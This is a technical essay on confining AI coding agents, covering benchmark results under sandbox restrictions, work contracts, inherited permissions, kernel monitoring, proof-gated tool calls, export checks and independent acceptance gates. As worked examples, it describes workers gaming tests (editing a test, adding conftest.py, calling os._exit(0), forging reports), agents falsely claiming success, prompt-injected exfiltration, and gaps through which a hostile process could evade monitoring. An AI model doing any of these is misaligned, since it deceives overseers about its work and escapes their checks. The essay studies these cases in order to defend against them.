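A start-up script for Anthropic's development container, copied in CodeFactor's *init firewall*, shows how easily this can happen. The script tries to download a page from `example.com` with `curl` and reports success if that fails, so it would also report success if `curl` were missing or the whole network were down. Another check, which requires GitHub's API to be reachable, catches both problems.

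The date-parser worker needs such tests too, although it has no network. It must be able to write in `/work`, start a child process, connect to itself over loopback and return a patch of permitted size. The best enablement test is a complete task in which the controller applies a known fix to a practice project and checks that all the project's tests pass inside the sandbox.

### What hardening did to twelve agents

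*Permission Denied* tested agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, at three levels of restriction. At the "control" level, the agent runs as root and can use the whole network and file system. The "non-root" level removes root privileges and almost nothing else. The "NIST-derived high" level restricts network access, file access and privileges. Its name refers to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls.

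| | Restriction at the strictest level | What the agent sees | NIST controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 205 domains through a proxy; no private addresses and no cloud metadata service (which can hand out credentials) | Web error 403 or a refused connection | SC-7, boundary protection |
| Files | System folders and most of the home folder read-only; workspace, temporary folders and the harness's caches writable | "Read-only file system" | AC-3, access; AC-4, information flow; SC-39, process isolation |
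| Privileges | Ordinary user, no `sudo`, `no_new_privs`, no capabilities, no setuid marks | "Operation not permitted" | AC-6, least privilege |

The mapping records which control motivated each restriction, and *Permission Denied* rightly and explicitly does not claim compliance. For example, the file restrictions map partly to information flow, but the agent can still read nearly everything, so the restrictions prevent tampering but not leaks.

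Each agent attempted every task three times at each level, for a total of 9,612 scored runs. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they discovered it through errors. The cost column compares the strictest level with the control.

| Model | Harness | Control | Non-root | Strictest | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23% |
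| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +31% |
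| Kimi K3 | Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| MiniMax M3 | Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34% |

Every agent succeeded less often and cost more under the strictest policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by far the most. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points. With three attempts per task, small differences between agents mean little. The results also depend on the harness as well as the model. When the project ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Grok Build instead of Codex, its success rate without restrictions fell from 71.9% to 34.5%. The Claude Fable 5 row includes results from Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety classifiers redirected 29.9% of requests to that model.

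Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks require something the policy forbids, such as installing a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The project showed that the other 82 have a permitted solution. On those, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% without root and to 65.1% under the full policy. Most of the loss therefore came with removing root, the first and simplest restriction. The later restrictions could still lower success if applied alone, because their effects overlap with the first. For example, an agent running as an ordinary user already can't write to system folders, so making them read-only changes nothing for it.

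The agents rarely gave up. Most of the additional failures were runs that reached the time limit, and nearly all the rest finished with a wrong solution. To find the source of the extra cost, the project ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks at the control and strictest levels. The median cost roughly tripled from the control level to the strictest on both tasks, although success held at 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source after the policy blocked the usual installation.

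An operator can predict much of this before using an agent. For 50 of the 82 tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked under the policy, and the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the other 32, the project had to write a new solution, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Running a known solution inside the profile is therefore an easy way to find the tasks on which agents will do worse. The date parser should be among the less affected tasks, since its image already contains everything the tests need. Agents would do worse on many others under `--network none` than in this study, because the benchmark's solutions to 36 of the 89 tasks download something.

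The study is weaker evidence about whether agents comply with a policy. It counted the operations that the sandbox refused. Of the 2,051 runs with complete records at the strictest level, 675 had at least one refusal. Network refusals were the most common and the most persistent, averaging 10.5 in each run that had any. The study estimates that 62% of them were repeated attempts to reach a destination that the sandbox had already blocked. But package installers retry automatically, and an agent can't defy a rule it doesn't know about. The study also didn't measure how well the sandbox would resist an attacker, only how often agents ran into its limits.

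The network restriction seems rather weak as a security measure. The benchmark's solutions needed 21 domains that weren't on the allowlist, but for all but one of the affected tasks, an equivalent file was available from a permitted site. For example, after the policy blocked Hugging Face, the project fetched model files from Amazon's cloud storage. The allowlist entry that permitted this covers every address ending in `amazonaws.com`, so an attacker could probably also use it to receive stolen files, as happened with GitHub in the Nx case.

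Hardening can also make benchmark results inaccurate. In one task, agents built the database program SQLite correctly in their workspace, but none of the 36 runs passed because the benchmark checked only the location where root would have installed it. After the project made the check accept the workspace too, 80.6% passed. The opposite error occurred in a task that required an agent to download a data set and count its tokens. The policy blocked the download, but 13 runs still passed because the benchmark checked only the number, which the model presumably supplied from memory.

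### Where the model runs

An agent needs to reach its model, which usually runs on a provider's servers, and `--network none` blocks that connection too. Docker warns that a less strict setting, an allowlist of only package sites, also blocks the coding agent's model.

In the date-parser configuration, the controller runs the model loop, so the worker needs no connection. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a move to this arrangement in a service that runs agents for customers. At first, the loop, the credentials and the generated code shared a container, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment to get the credentials. Anthropic then moved the loop out of the container. The loop now calls the container as a tool, sending it a command and getting text back.

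Anthropic reports practical benefits too. If a container fails, the loop receives an error and can start a new container. Sessions that don't need a container no longer wait for one, and the median time to the first word of a reply fell by about 60%.

The change doesn't keep every credential away from the code. Anthropic uses a repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox, then connects the token to the local Git settings so `git push` works without the agent handling the token. The post doesn't explain how this connection works, but if the token is stored in the settings file, generated code can read it.

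Even with "no network" set, anything a test prints leaves the machine when the loop runs outside the sandbox, because the controller sends the output of every command to the model's provider. A web-fetching tool would give a hijacked model another way to send out that output, so the controller for the date parser should offer only the tool that runs commands.

Many ready-made agents, such as Claude Code, combine the loop and the command tool in one program that is hard to split, so the whole agent has to run in the worker, with one mediated route to the model. In Anthropic's version, the container still runs with `--network none`, but the operator shares a local socket with it. The agent sends its model requests to a port inside the container, a small relay passes them through the socket, and a proxy on the host adds the key and forwards them. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a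 similar design, in which a separate container holds the model keys and the agent's container never receives them.

All code in the worker can use that route, including a malicious test, which could run up a bill or upload files to an attacker's account, as in the Cowork case. The proxy should accept only model queries, replace any key the worker supplies, and limit the size, number and total cost of requests. The conformance tests need three more entries: an ordinary model query succeeds, a file upload fails, and a query sent with someone else's key reaches the provider with the operator's key.

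Keeping the loop in the controller is the better choice for a new system because the worker then has no outside connection for an operator to misconfigure. For an existing agent, a mediated route is usually less work than rewriting the agent and much safer than opening the network.

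## What a contract adds to the sandbox

Suppose the worker that should repair the date parser instead changes the test that expects 29 February 2028 to be a valid date, so that it expects an error. All 40 tests now pass, but the parser still rejects the date. The worker returns a small patch, having contacted nobody and stayed within its memory and time limits, so every setting in the restricted-worker profile has worked.

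The hardening profile can't forbid changes to tests for every task, because the next worker's job may be to correct one. The controller therefore needs a statement of what each worker was supposed to do.

Agents seem to cheat in this way only rarely. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested fourteen coding-agent configurations on small repositories, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most configurations never reported success after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Still, an operator who runs thousands of unattended jobs should expect to see this behavior, and an attacker could use a prompt injection to request it directly.

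### A contract for the date parser

Work contracts have no standard format, so the field names in this example are illustrative. `COMMIT` stands for the identifier of one exact version of the project.

```
job: job-417
input:
  commit: COMMIT
  image: registry.example/python-worker@sha256:DIGEST
may_change: [dates/parser.py]
network: none
calls: {run_command: 80}
budget: {minutes: 20, memory: 4GiB, processes: 128, model_usd: 3}
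output:
  patch: {max_bytes: 65536}
  conditions:
    - all 40 tests from COMMIT pass
    - 29 February is valid in 2032, invalid in 2027 and 2100
  or: a report explaining why the task is blocked
stop: [finished, blocked, budget_spent, cancelled]
accept_by: release-gate
guidance: Fix the general rule. Do not special-case one date.
```

Different parts of the system have to make these clauses hold, and one clause has nothing behind it.

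| Clause | Status | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| `commit`, `image` | Enforced by the controller | It exports exactly this version and starts exactly this image |
| `may_change` | Checked after the run | The controller reads the file names in the patch and refuses any other file |
| `network` | Enforced by the sandbox | The container has an empty network namespace |
| `calls` | Enforced by the controller | It offers the model one tool and counts the uses |
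| `memory`, `processes` | Enforced by the sandbox | The kernel applies the control group's limits |
| `minutes`, `model_usd` | Enforced by the controller | It keeps the time and the bill, and kills the container |
| `max_bytes` | Enforced by the controller | It stops reading one byte past the limit |
| `conditions` | Checked after the run | A trusted process runs the original tests and the extra dates |
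| `or` (a blocked report) | Checked after the run | A person or program decides whether the reason holds |
| `stop` | Enforced by the controller | It ends the loop on any of the four events |
| `accept_by` | Enforced by the controller | It passes the patch only to the gate, and the worker has no login for the repository |
| `guidance` | Only stated to the model | Nothing |

`may_change` lists what the worker may edit, which is safer than a rule against editing tests. `pytest` automatically loads a file called `conftest.py`, and code in that file can remove tests from the run. A worker could therefore add a `conftest.py` that removes tests without editing any test file.

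An operator could also make the test folder read-only inside the container, so that the sandbox enforces part of this clause. The worker would then get an error immediately and could change course, instead of losing the whole job at the end. But it also couldn't add a temporary print statement to a test, which is a normal way to debug.

The budget is hard to enforce because a model call's exact usage is unknown until the call finishes. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) tracks six quantities, including tokens, seconds and retries, and compares them with their limits before every iteration. This check can stop the next iteration but can't prevent an overrun within the current one. The controller should therefore reserve the maximum each model call could use before sending it.

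*OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, defines required outputs in a simple way that is worth copying. Its "artifact contract" pairs each required file path with a test of the file's bytes that returns 0 or 1. The agent satisfies the contract only if every file exists and every test returns 1, so a good result in one file can't make up for a missing file.

The contract should also let the worker report honestly that it could not complete the task, because the failing test may be wrong or the fix may belong in a file that the worker isn't allowed to change. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) defines a contract's acceptable outcomes to include justified abstentions and requests for help. Without such an option, the worker can finish only by making the tests pass by whatever means it finds.

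The stopping conditions apply whether or not the work succeeded. *Agent Contracts* (2026) lists running out of any one resource, reaching the time limit, being cancelled from outside and hitting an unrecoverable error. In the example, "finished" means only that the model has stopped issuing commands, so the controller doesn't treat it as evidence that the parser works.

### Clauses that only the model sees

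The last line of the contract is an instruction to write a general fix. The model will probably comply, but nothing prevents it from writing `if text == "29 February 2028"` into the parser instead. The condition about 2032 catches that particular trick, but only after the run. The instruction works only if the model chooses to follow it, and the sandbox was built not to depend on that choice.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compares a stated rule with an enforced one. Dhuri put a 278-word rules file in small test repositories and ran four coding agents there with their permission prompts off. Three of the agents were also given four temptations to break the rules, such as a documented but forbidden web route and an instruction planted in the project's content. In half of these runs, a gate (a simple filter with no model in it) blocked forbidden requests from the agent to a mock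 web service.

The agents rarely attempted forbidden requests. In 90 steps behind the gate, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model made all 5 attempts, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it, and the gate blocked them all. In 45 runs without the gate, in which the agents had a neutral file of the same length, 7 forbidden requests reached the service, which rejected 3 of them.

These numbers can't show whether the rules file reduced the attempts, because they are too small and because an error in Dhuri's script meant he never ran the file without the gate at the three boundaries that involved web requests. The file may have had some effect, since OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all 5 runs without the file, and no token reached the service in the 5 runs with it. A stated rule may well change what an agent usually does, but it doesn't prevent the agent from breaking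 the rule.

Stated rules can also do harm. The file required idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and also required agents to do exactly what the task called for. In these repositories the two rules conflicted. Codex followed the first, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The hidden tests reflected Dhuri's own reading of the conflict, so Codex's choice wasn't obviously unreasonable. A person writing a contract can easily create such a conflict without noticing.

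The controller should tell the model every clause of the contract, including the enforced ones. The agents in *Permission Denied* had to discover their limits through errors, and they spent a lot of money on workarounds. *ScienceCUA* (2026) runs agents in separate sessions and gives each session a contract with seven parts: the prompt, the input scope, the allowed tools, the tool budget, the output format, a validation program and a rule for ending the session.

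### From design by contract to declared builds

The word "contract" comes from software engineering. Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel in the 1980s, called his method "design by contract". Each routine in a program has a precondition, which the caller must meet, and a postcondition, which the routine must then meet. For example, a square-root routine might require a non-negative number and guarantee a result whose square is that number. The caller is then at fault if the program fails on −4, but the routine is at fault if it gives the wrong answer for 4.

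Eiffel can check these conditions while the program runs, but the method is meant to catch accidental errors. The caller, the routine and the checks run in the same program and share its memory, so a hostile routine could tamper with the checks. A contract for an untrusted worker keeps Meyer's division of duties but runs the checks where the worker can't alter them.

Software builds went through a similar change. Make, a build tool from the 1970s, lets a developer declare which files each output depends on, but it doesn't stop a command from reading other files. Bazel, a later tool from Google, can run each build step in a sandbox that contains only the declared inputs, and it reports an error if a declared output is missing. Nix, another build tool, normally blocks network access during build steps, but it allows access if the step's author has declared a hash of the result in advance, and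 it rejects any result that doesn't match. This check on the output replaces the restriction on access, but it protects only against wrong results, because the step could still send data out.

In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply Meyer's idea to coding agents at MewDesign, where they work. One of their agents releases new versions to a test environment. Its contract lists what triggers it, what it must read first, what it may and may not do, what proves success and when it must stop. The agent may merge one approved version and start a test deployment, but it may not touch the production system or treat an accepted request as a finished deployment.

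Approval at MewDesign applies to one exact commit. In one case, a reply that added words to the approval phrase didn't count, and the work waited about two hours for the exact phrase. When someone later changed the code, the earlier approval and test results lapsed, and the workflow stopped instead of reusing them. This was a single episode, and Pang and colleagues don't generalize from it.

They also mark how strongly each control holds, which few descriptions of agent systems do. Code compares the approved commit with the current one. Some of the limits on scope exist only in the agent's instructions. The rule that only one agent works on an item at a time relies on the agents' cooperation, so two could still work on the same item.

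### Limits a child inherits from its parent

A worker may start helpers, and a contract is of little use if a helper can do what the worker can't. CodeWhale, a coding program for open models, addresses this with a "worker runtime profile", which records whether a worker may write files or use the network, how much shell access it has, which tools it may call and how many further levels of helpers it may start.

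When a worker requests a helper, CodeWhale computes the helper's profile from the request and the parent's profile. The helper can write only if both the request and the parent's profile allow it. It gets the stricter of the two shell settings and only the requested tools that the parent also has. If the parent has two levels of delegation left and the request is for 99, the helper gets one. A read-only researcher that requests a helper with full powers therefore gets a read-only helper. This works at any depth because combining permissions this way never gives a helper a permission its parent lacks.

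However, the guarantee depends on what the fields cover. CodeWhale's "verifier" role may not write files, but this restriction applies only to CodeWhale's own editing tools. The role also has full shell access so that it can run tests, and shell commands can edit files. Unless a sandbox underneath prevents it, a verifier could change the tests it is supposed to run. A helper may also request a different model provider from its parent's. The code's comments describe the choice of model as granting no capability, but the choice of provider determines which company receives the project's text.

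The controller has to divide a budget among helpers or charge them all to one account, rather than let each inherit the full limit. Otherwise, a worker with 3 dollars left could start two helpers that spend 6 dollars between them. CodeWhale's profile limits how many levels deep helpers can be nested, but not the number of helpers at each level.

### Limits tied to a computing job

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses shared research computers, where an agent usually runs with all the rights of the scientist who started it. If the scientist works on three projects, the agent can read the data of all three, even if its task concerns only one.

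The AEGIS system gives each agent a profile derived from its task. The profile covers files, network destinations, tools, running time, memory, and the flow of data between projects and agents. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, the program that schedules work on the cluster, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive profile later. The date parser could use the same method. If the controller signs the contract together with the name `job-417`, anyone can later check which terms applied to that run.

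AEGIS relies more on monitoring the job than on restricting it. Small monitoring programs in the kernel record when the agent opens files, reads, writes, makes connections, sends data or starts programs. A collector on the machine sends a signed report to a central verifier, every second by default. The verifier compares the report with the profile. Depending on the violation, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its access to shared files, suspend it or end it.

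The first forbidden action therefore succeeds. In tests with four kinds of attack, AEGIS detected each one in all three trials, typically half a second after it began. By then the attacks had sent between 50 and 519 bytes, enough to contain a 40-character Amazon secret key. On a 10-gigabit connection, an attack could send about 600 megabytes in half a second. Li and colleagues acknowledge this window and suggest shorter intervals or direct blocking for the most sensitive resources.

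The monitoring may also have gaps. The six system calls it hooks don't include `openat2`, a newer call for opening files, or `sendmsg`, one of several calls for sending data. A hostile program that used those calls might avoid some of the records. For the date parser, an empty network namespace is simpler and prevents any data from leaving over the network. AEGIS makes more sense for a job that needs broad access, where the operator can't block everything that might go wrong.

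### A proof for every action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, aim to prevent contract violations with a mathematical guarantee. The agent runs in a sandbox and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. With each tool call, it must supply a formal proof that the call can't break the contract. A proof gate checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is correct. (The paper calls this gate the Airlock; Abdollahi and colleagues' system of the same name is a different one.) Having the agent supply the proof and the gate check it is an approach taken from earlier work on "proof-carrying code". It relies on proofs usually being much easier to check than to find.

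The main example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. That hotel has no rating yet, so there is no proof that the booking is allowed, and the gate blocks it. Later, the agent follows an instruction injected through an email and tries to send the passport to a stranger's address. The gate blocks this too, and in both cases it does so without having to detect the commission or the injection.

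Let *C(s)* mean that a state *s* of the records satisfies every clause. Each tool has a model *D(i, s, s′)*, which is true if a call with input *i*, starting in state *s*, could pass through state *s′*. The agent may see only part of the state. To make a call, it must prove two things for every active state *s* that satisfies *C* and matches what it can see:

- there is at least one *s′* for which *D(i, s, s′)* is true;
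- every *s′* for which *D(i, s, s′)* is true satisfies *C(s′)*.

The first requirement rules out calls that the model doesn't describe, which would otherwise trivially meet the second. Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a hotel, rated 8, for at most 1,100 more. Every state the call can pass through has a total of at most 2,000 euros, so the proof is easy. For 1,101 euros, the statement is false and has no proof. The records can change while the agent works on a proof, so the proof must also hold after a chosen number of the gate's own control steps.

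The central theorem is that *C* holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. It rests on four assumptions: the checker accepts only true statements, the tool models include everything the tools can do, the gate starts the contract in a state that satisfies *C* and keeps *C* true between calls, and the gate runs as specified. The proof is by induction. The first state satisfies *C*, and any call or control step that begins in a state satisfying *C* passes only through states that satisfy it, so the next step also begins in one.

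This theorem is about records. Ciliberto and colleagues extend it to the real world by requiring that the records describe the world correctly and that the clauses be enough for the safety the parties want. They extend the guarantee to every agent by requiring isolation, which means that the agent acts on the system only through calls that the gate selects. Nothing else it does, through files, network connections, shared memory or messages to other programs, may change the world, the records or a tool while it runs.

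Suppose somebody leaves the sandbox's network open and the agent finds the family's card number. It books a hotel directly for 1,500 euros, which brings the real total to 2,400. The proof then fails in one of three ways, depending on what happens to the records:

- If the records still show 900 euros, they no longer describe the world. The gate goes on accepting correct proofs about a budget that the agent has already overspent.
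- If the records do show the new spending, the state has changed in a way that the tool models left out. The proofs covered other outcomes than the real one.
- If the author widens the models to include anything the agent might do directly, every call could now pass through a state over the limit. No call has a proof any more, and even the gate's own waiting step can't meet its requirement.

The checker works correctly in all of these cases. A worker on the date parser with a valid `git push` token would defeat its contract in the same way, by changing the repository while the controller waits for a patch. A contract with strong guarantees therefore needs the sandbox at least as much as a plain profile does. According to the paper, isolation isn't strictly necessary, because an agent may keep direct access to something if the models cover every effect that access could have. In practice,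 removing the access is usually easier than modelling its effects.

The connection to the model's provider is a more awkward exception. The paper allows it if the contract does, but any confidentiality clause must then treat the provider as a recipient of the confidential information.

CodeWhale, AEGIS and Proof-Carrying Contracts are at different stages of development. Proof-Carrying Contracts sounds the most finished because of its subtitle, "Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break".

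| | Already implemented | Proposed or untested |
|---|---|---|
| CodeWhale, version 0.8.62 | The calculation of a helper's limits, with tests; the program builds and stores the profiles | Enforcement of every field while the worker runs, which the code describes as follow-up work |
| Li and colleagues | Monitoring, reports and verification, measured on one machine; code that passes decisions to Slurm | Use on a large cluster, which they only simulated; the quality of profiles that a language model writes from a task description |
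| Ciliberto and colleagues | Definitions and proofs that a computer has checked in the Lean proof language; published code | Models that help people write contracts; a shared stock of ready-made tool models; any measurement of whether agents find proofs in time and at a bearable cost |

Proofs would add little for the date parser. The worker affects nothing outside the sandbox until somebody accepts its patch, and running the tests checks most of what a proof would have to show. Proofs are better suited to actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and disclosures.

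### Is this only access control?

Much of the example contract is ordinary access control, which decides who may do what to which object. `network`, `calls` and `may_change` are permissions. An administrator could create a new account for each job, give it those permissions and delete it afterwards, and operating systems have supported this for decades. CodeWhale's profile, described as a "capability contract", is also a set of permissions, because it contains no task, input or required result.

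Rules that depend on earlier events are not unique to contracts either. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes contracts about the order, history and number of an agent's tool calls, which a supervisor can apply before a call runs. For example, a contract could allow a refund only after an approval. But Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a system called FORGE already enforces authorization rules based on the history of a run.

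Tying permissions to a task is a real but modest improvement. For example, a contract can allow a worker to change `dates/parser.py` for one job, starting from a specific commit, for twenty minutes. When the job ends, no permissions remain for a later attacker to use. A good access-control system can do all of this too. The contract is mostly a practical convenience, giving the controller one document from which to derive the settings.

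Output conditions are harder to reduce to permissions. A worker can follow every access rule and still sleep for twenty minutes and return nothing, or return a parser that accepts every date. The contract therefore specifies what the worker must deliver as well as what it must not do. As the Nix example shows, a condition on the result can sometimes make a permission safe to grant.

A sceptic can correctly say that acceptance is formally a permission too, since it allows a patch to be merged if the tests pass. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* treats payment this way. The gate holds the agency's fee, and the tool that pays it out requires a completed trip. But someone still has to decide what counts as a finished trip or a correct parser, and no list of users, files and operations contains that information.

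It also matters who applies the condition. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a project in stages, compared the agents' own tests with hidden ones. Agents ended 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, barely above the 50.4% for all stages. Feature work is harder than a leap-year fix, so a worker fixing the date parser should do better. Even so, a worker's report that its tests pass is weak evidence, so `accept_by` names a gate outside the worker's control.

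Finally, a contract gives the controller duties, much as Meyer's preconditions bind the caller. The controller has to supply the right commit and an image in which the tests can run. If the 40 tests can't start because a library is missing, the controller is at fault, and retrying with a better model won't help. In the travel example, the duty is to pay. Once the agent proves that the trip is complete, the gate pays the agency, and the family can't withhold the money.

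A contract adds protection only to the extent that its conditions cover what matters. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so every step can carry a valid proof even though the trip is useless. Similarly, if the date-parser contract had mentioned only 2032 and 2027, a parser that treats every fourth year as a leap year would meet every clause but accept 29 February 2100, even though 2100 is not a leap year.

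## Checking the work before it leaves the sandbox

A sandbox limits what the worker's code can do inside it, but not what other programs later do with the files the worker returns. Suppose the date-parser worker fixes the leap-year bug and also adds three lines to `dates/parser.py` that read `~/.aws/credentials` and post the contents to a stranger's server. These lines achieve nothing inside the sandbox, which has no credentials and no network, and all 40 tests pass. They start working when the developer runs the repaired program on a laptop.

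Configuration files carry the same risk, as the earlier cases of Git hooks and editor settings showed. NVIDIA also lists skills (packaged instructions for an agent) among the things that often run outside the sandbox. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported that leading coding agents were open to escapes in which software outside the sandbox reads what the agent wrote.

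The controller therefore needs an export check to decide whether files may leave the sandbox, as well as the acceptance gate to decide whether the work is good enough to use.

### Export rules

An export check should list what may leave and refuse everything else. For the date parser the list is short.

| | Rule | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| File type | One patch in plain text | Programs, archives, documents with macros |
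| Path | Exactly `dates/parser.py` | Git hooks, editor settings, build scripts, test configuration |
| Links | None | Changes that land on a file somewhere else |
| Size | At most 64 KiB | Results that fill the disk or are too long to review |
| Executable content | No executable permission and no new imports | Scripts that start by themselves, and the simplest ways to reach files or the network |

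The controller has to judge a file's type by its contents, since the worker chooses its name. Plain text needs checking too, because some invisible characters make an editor display code in a different order from the one Python reads, so a reviewer may approve something other than what runs. A spreadsheet program can treat a cell that begins with `=` in a data table as a formula. Archives are riskier, because a small one can unpack into an enormous file or write files outside the folder where someone extracts it.

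Permitting only one exact path avoids the usual gaps in a deny list. For example, a rule that blocks `.git/hooks` could miss `.GIT/hooks`, which is the same folder on most Macs.

The security firm Wiz advises makers of coding assistants to resolve links before asking for approval and to flag any write that lands outside the project, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*. An unattended export can refuse links altogether. The plain `diff` command that collects the worker's result can't describe links or permissions, but Git's patch format can, and common tools for applying patches understand it. A hostile process in the container might tamper with the output of `diff` to add Git-format entries, so the controller should check for entries that create links or set permissions and reject them.

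The rule on executable content is the weakest, because a coding task has to return code. A leap-year fix needs no new imports, so refusing them doesn't get in the way of the fix, and it stops a careless attacker. But Python code can load a module without an `import` line, so somebody still has to read the patch before it runs anywhere valuable. A ten-line patch to one file is much easier to review than a whole returned folder.

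### Hard and soft evidence

A harmless patch can still be useless, so the controller also needs evidence that the worker did the job. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han et al., 2026) argues that developers rely too heavily on training models to be safe, and that the harness should enforce safety while the agent runs. The contract it proposes uses sandboxes, permission gates, filters and monitors to prevent harmful actions. It also requires evidence, so the harness doesn't accept the work as complete until the run's record contains specific items that a program can verify.

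Evidence is hard if a deterministic program can check it against something outside the agent, without relying on the agent's reasoning. Soft evidence depends on trusting what the model wrote. The worker's message that all 40 tests pass is soft evidence, even when it is true. A trusted program can produce hard evidence by rerunning the tests or, for a legal document, by looking up each cited case in an outside source.

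Hard evidence can still be wrong, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable tests lead to wrong decisions. Their formal definition is also looser than the idea behind it. It only requires that some program can answer "accept" or "reject", so a program that always accepts would qualify. The value of hard evidence therefore depends on how well someone chose the check.

Their record of a run is a sequence of events, such as tool calls, file changes, test results and human approvals. Event *i* has a type *kᵢ*, a time *tᵢ*, contents *pᵢ* and a hash *hᵢ*, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever its input does. The hash also covers the previous event's hash:

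*hᵢ = H(kᵢ, tᵢ, pᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)*

The paper's formula feeds the whole event into *H*, including the hash it is computing, which can't be meant literally. If someone edits event 3, its hash no longer matches the one that went into event 4. For a code patch, Ng and colleagues require four linked events: the file change, the test command, the test result and a commit that connects them.

A patch that steals data can still pass its tests. The parser with three extra lines does, because the tests provide strong evidence about date handling but none about theft. This arrangement therefore offers less protection than claimed in the example, where an attacker who gets past every preventive layer still fails because the agent can't produce a valid test run for such a patch.

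### The incident and system audits

Ng and colleagues collected 52 publicly reported failures of agents and language models, dating from March 2016 to January 2026, to show that protection outside the model matters. They judged that a working layer of protection could have fully prevented 40 of the failures and partly prevented 11. They attributed the remaining failure, which involved Meta's Diplomacy-playing program CICERO, mainly to the system's internal goals.

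Ng and colleagues made these judgements in hindsight, from public accounts, while arguing for the conclusion. They also counted filters and monitors as protective layers. These miss things in practice, so "preventable" means only that a layer could have worked. The paper is fairly open about these limits. It marks one case as disputed, includes the individual decisions, acknowledges that English-language reports are overrepresented, and presents the survey as a recurring pattern rather than proof of what caused each incident. The figure of 40 out of 52 is best read as an optimistic estimate.

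A related audit covers 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which a system wrongly claimed success. By the audit's estimate, a test run would have exposed 7 of these and a citation check 8. Five called for human approval. Some of the cases involved destructive actions, for which evidence at the end comes too late. A gate can keep the job from being marked finished, but it can't restore a deleted database. Preventing the deletion takes a sandbox or a permission check beforehand.

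The audit of products is more directly useful to an operator. Among 12 public agent systems, 11 recorded tool output and 9 recorded file changes, but only 2 documented a gate that checks evidence before accepting the work. Those two were GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which relies on the project's existing automatic tests, and OSWorld, a benchmark that checks the result of a task by running code. Four more had partial gates. The audit scored public documentation, so a product with an undocumented gate would have scored badly. An operator can also build a gate around a product that lacks one. Still, most of these systems already collect much of the evidence and leave the user to check it.

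### Keeping the gate out of the worker's reach

Adding a gate isn't enough if the worker can influence its decision. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies a loop in which a worker attempts a task and a gate checks the result, until the gate accepts or a fixed budget runs out. The paper calls a gate independent if it is separate from the worker, doesn't receive the worker's transcript, and runs code the worker can't write to.

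The transcript is the worker's account of what it did. If the gate is a model, a persuasive account may lead it to approve work it should reject, and an instruction injected into the account may control it. An ordinary script is also vulnerable if it searches the worker's output for "40 passed", because the worker can print that text without running the tests. The gate should therefore read only the patch and the project.

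The rule about code addresses the common practice of keeping the checking step in the same repository as the work, which lets one commit alter both. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' design, whoever sets up a task lists the protected files beforehand, including the gate's code, its reference data and the settings that decide which tests run. After each attempt, the controller checks these files for changes. If it finds any, it ends the run without starting the gate.

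The list also determines whether a failed check counts as the worker's fault or the gate's. If the worker's own file is unreadable, the gate rejects the work and the worker can try again. If the gate's reference data is unreadable, retrying can't help, so the run should stop. Before the project adopted this rule, 24 of its own checkers stopped the run over problems the worker could have fixed.

Protecting the gate's files doesn't fully protect its result, because testing a patch means running the worker's code. `pytest` loads `dates/parser.py` into its own process. If the parser calls `os._exit(0)` as it loads, that process ends with exit code 0, which means success, before any test runs. A gate that checks only the exit code accepts the patch. Requiring a report that lists 40 passing tests by name prevents this, but hostile code in the same process could also forge the report.

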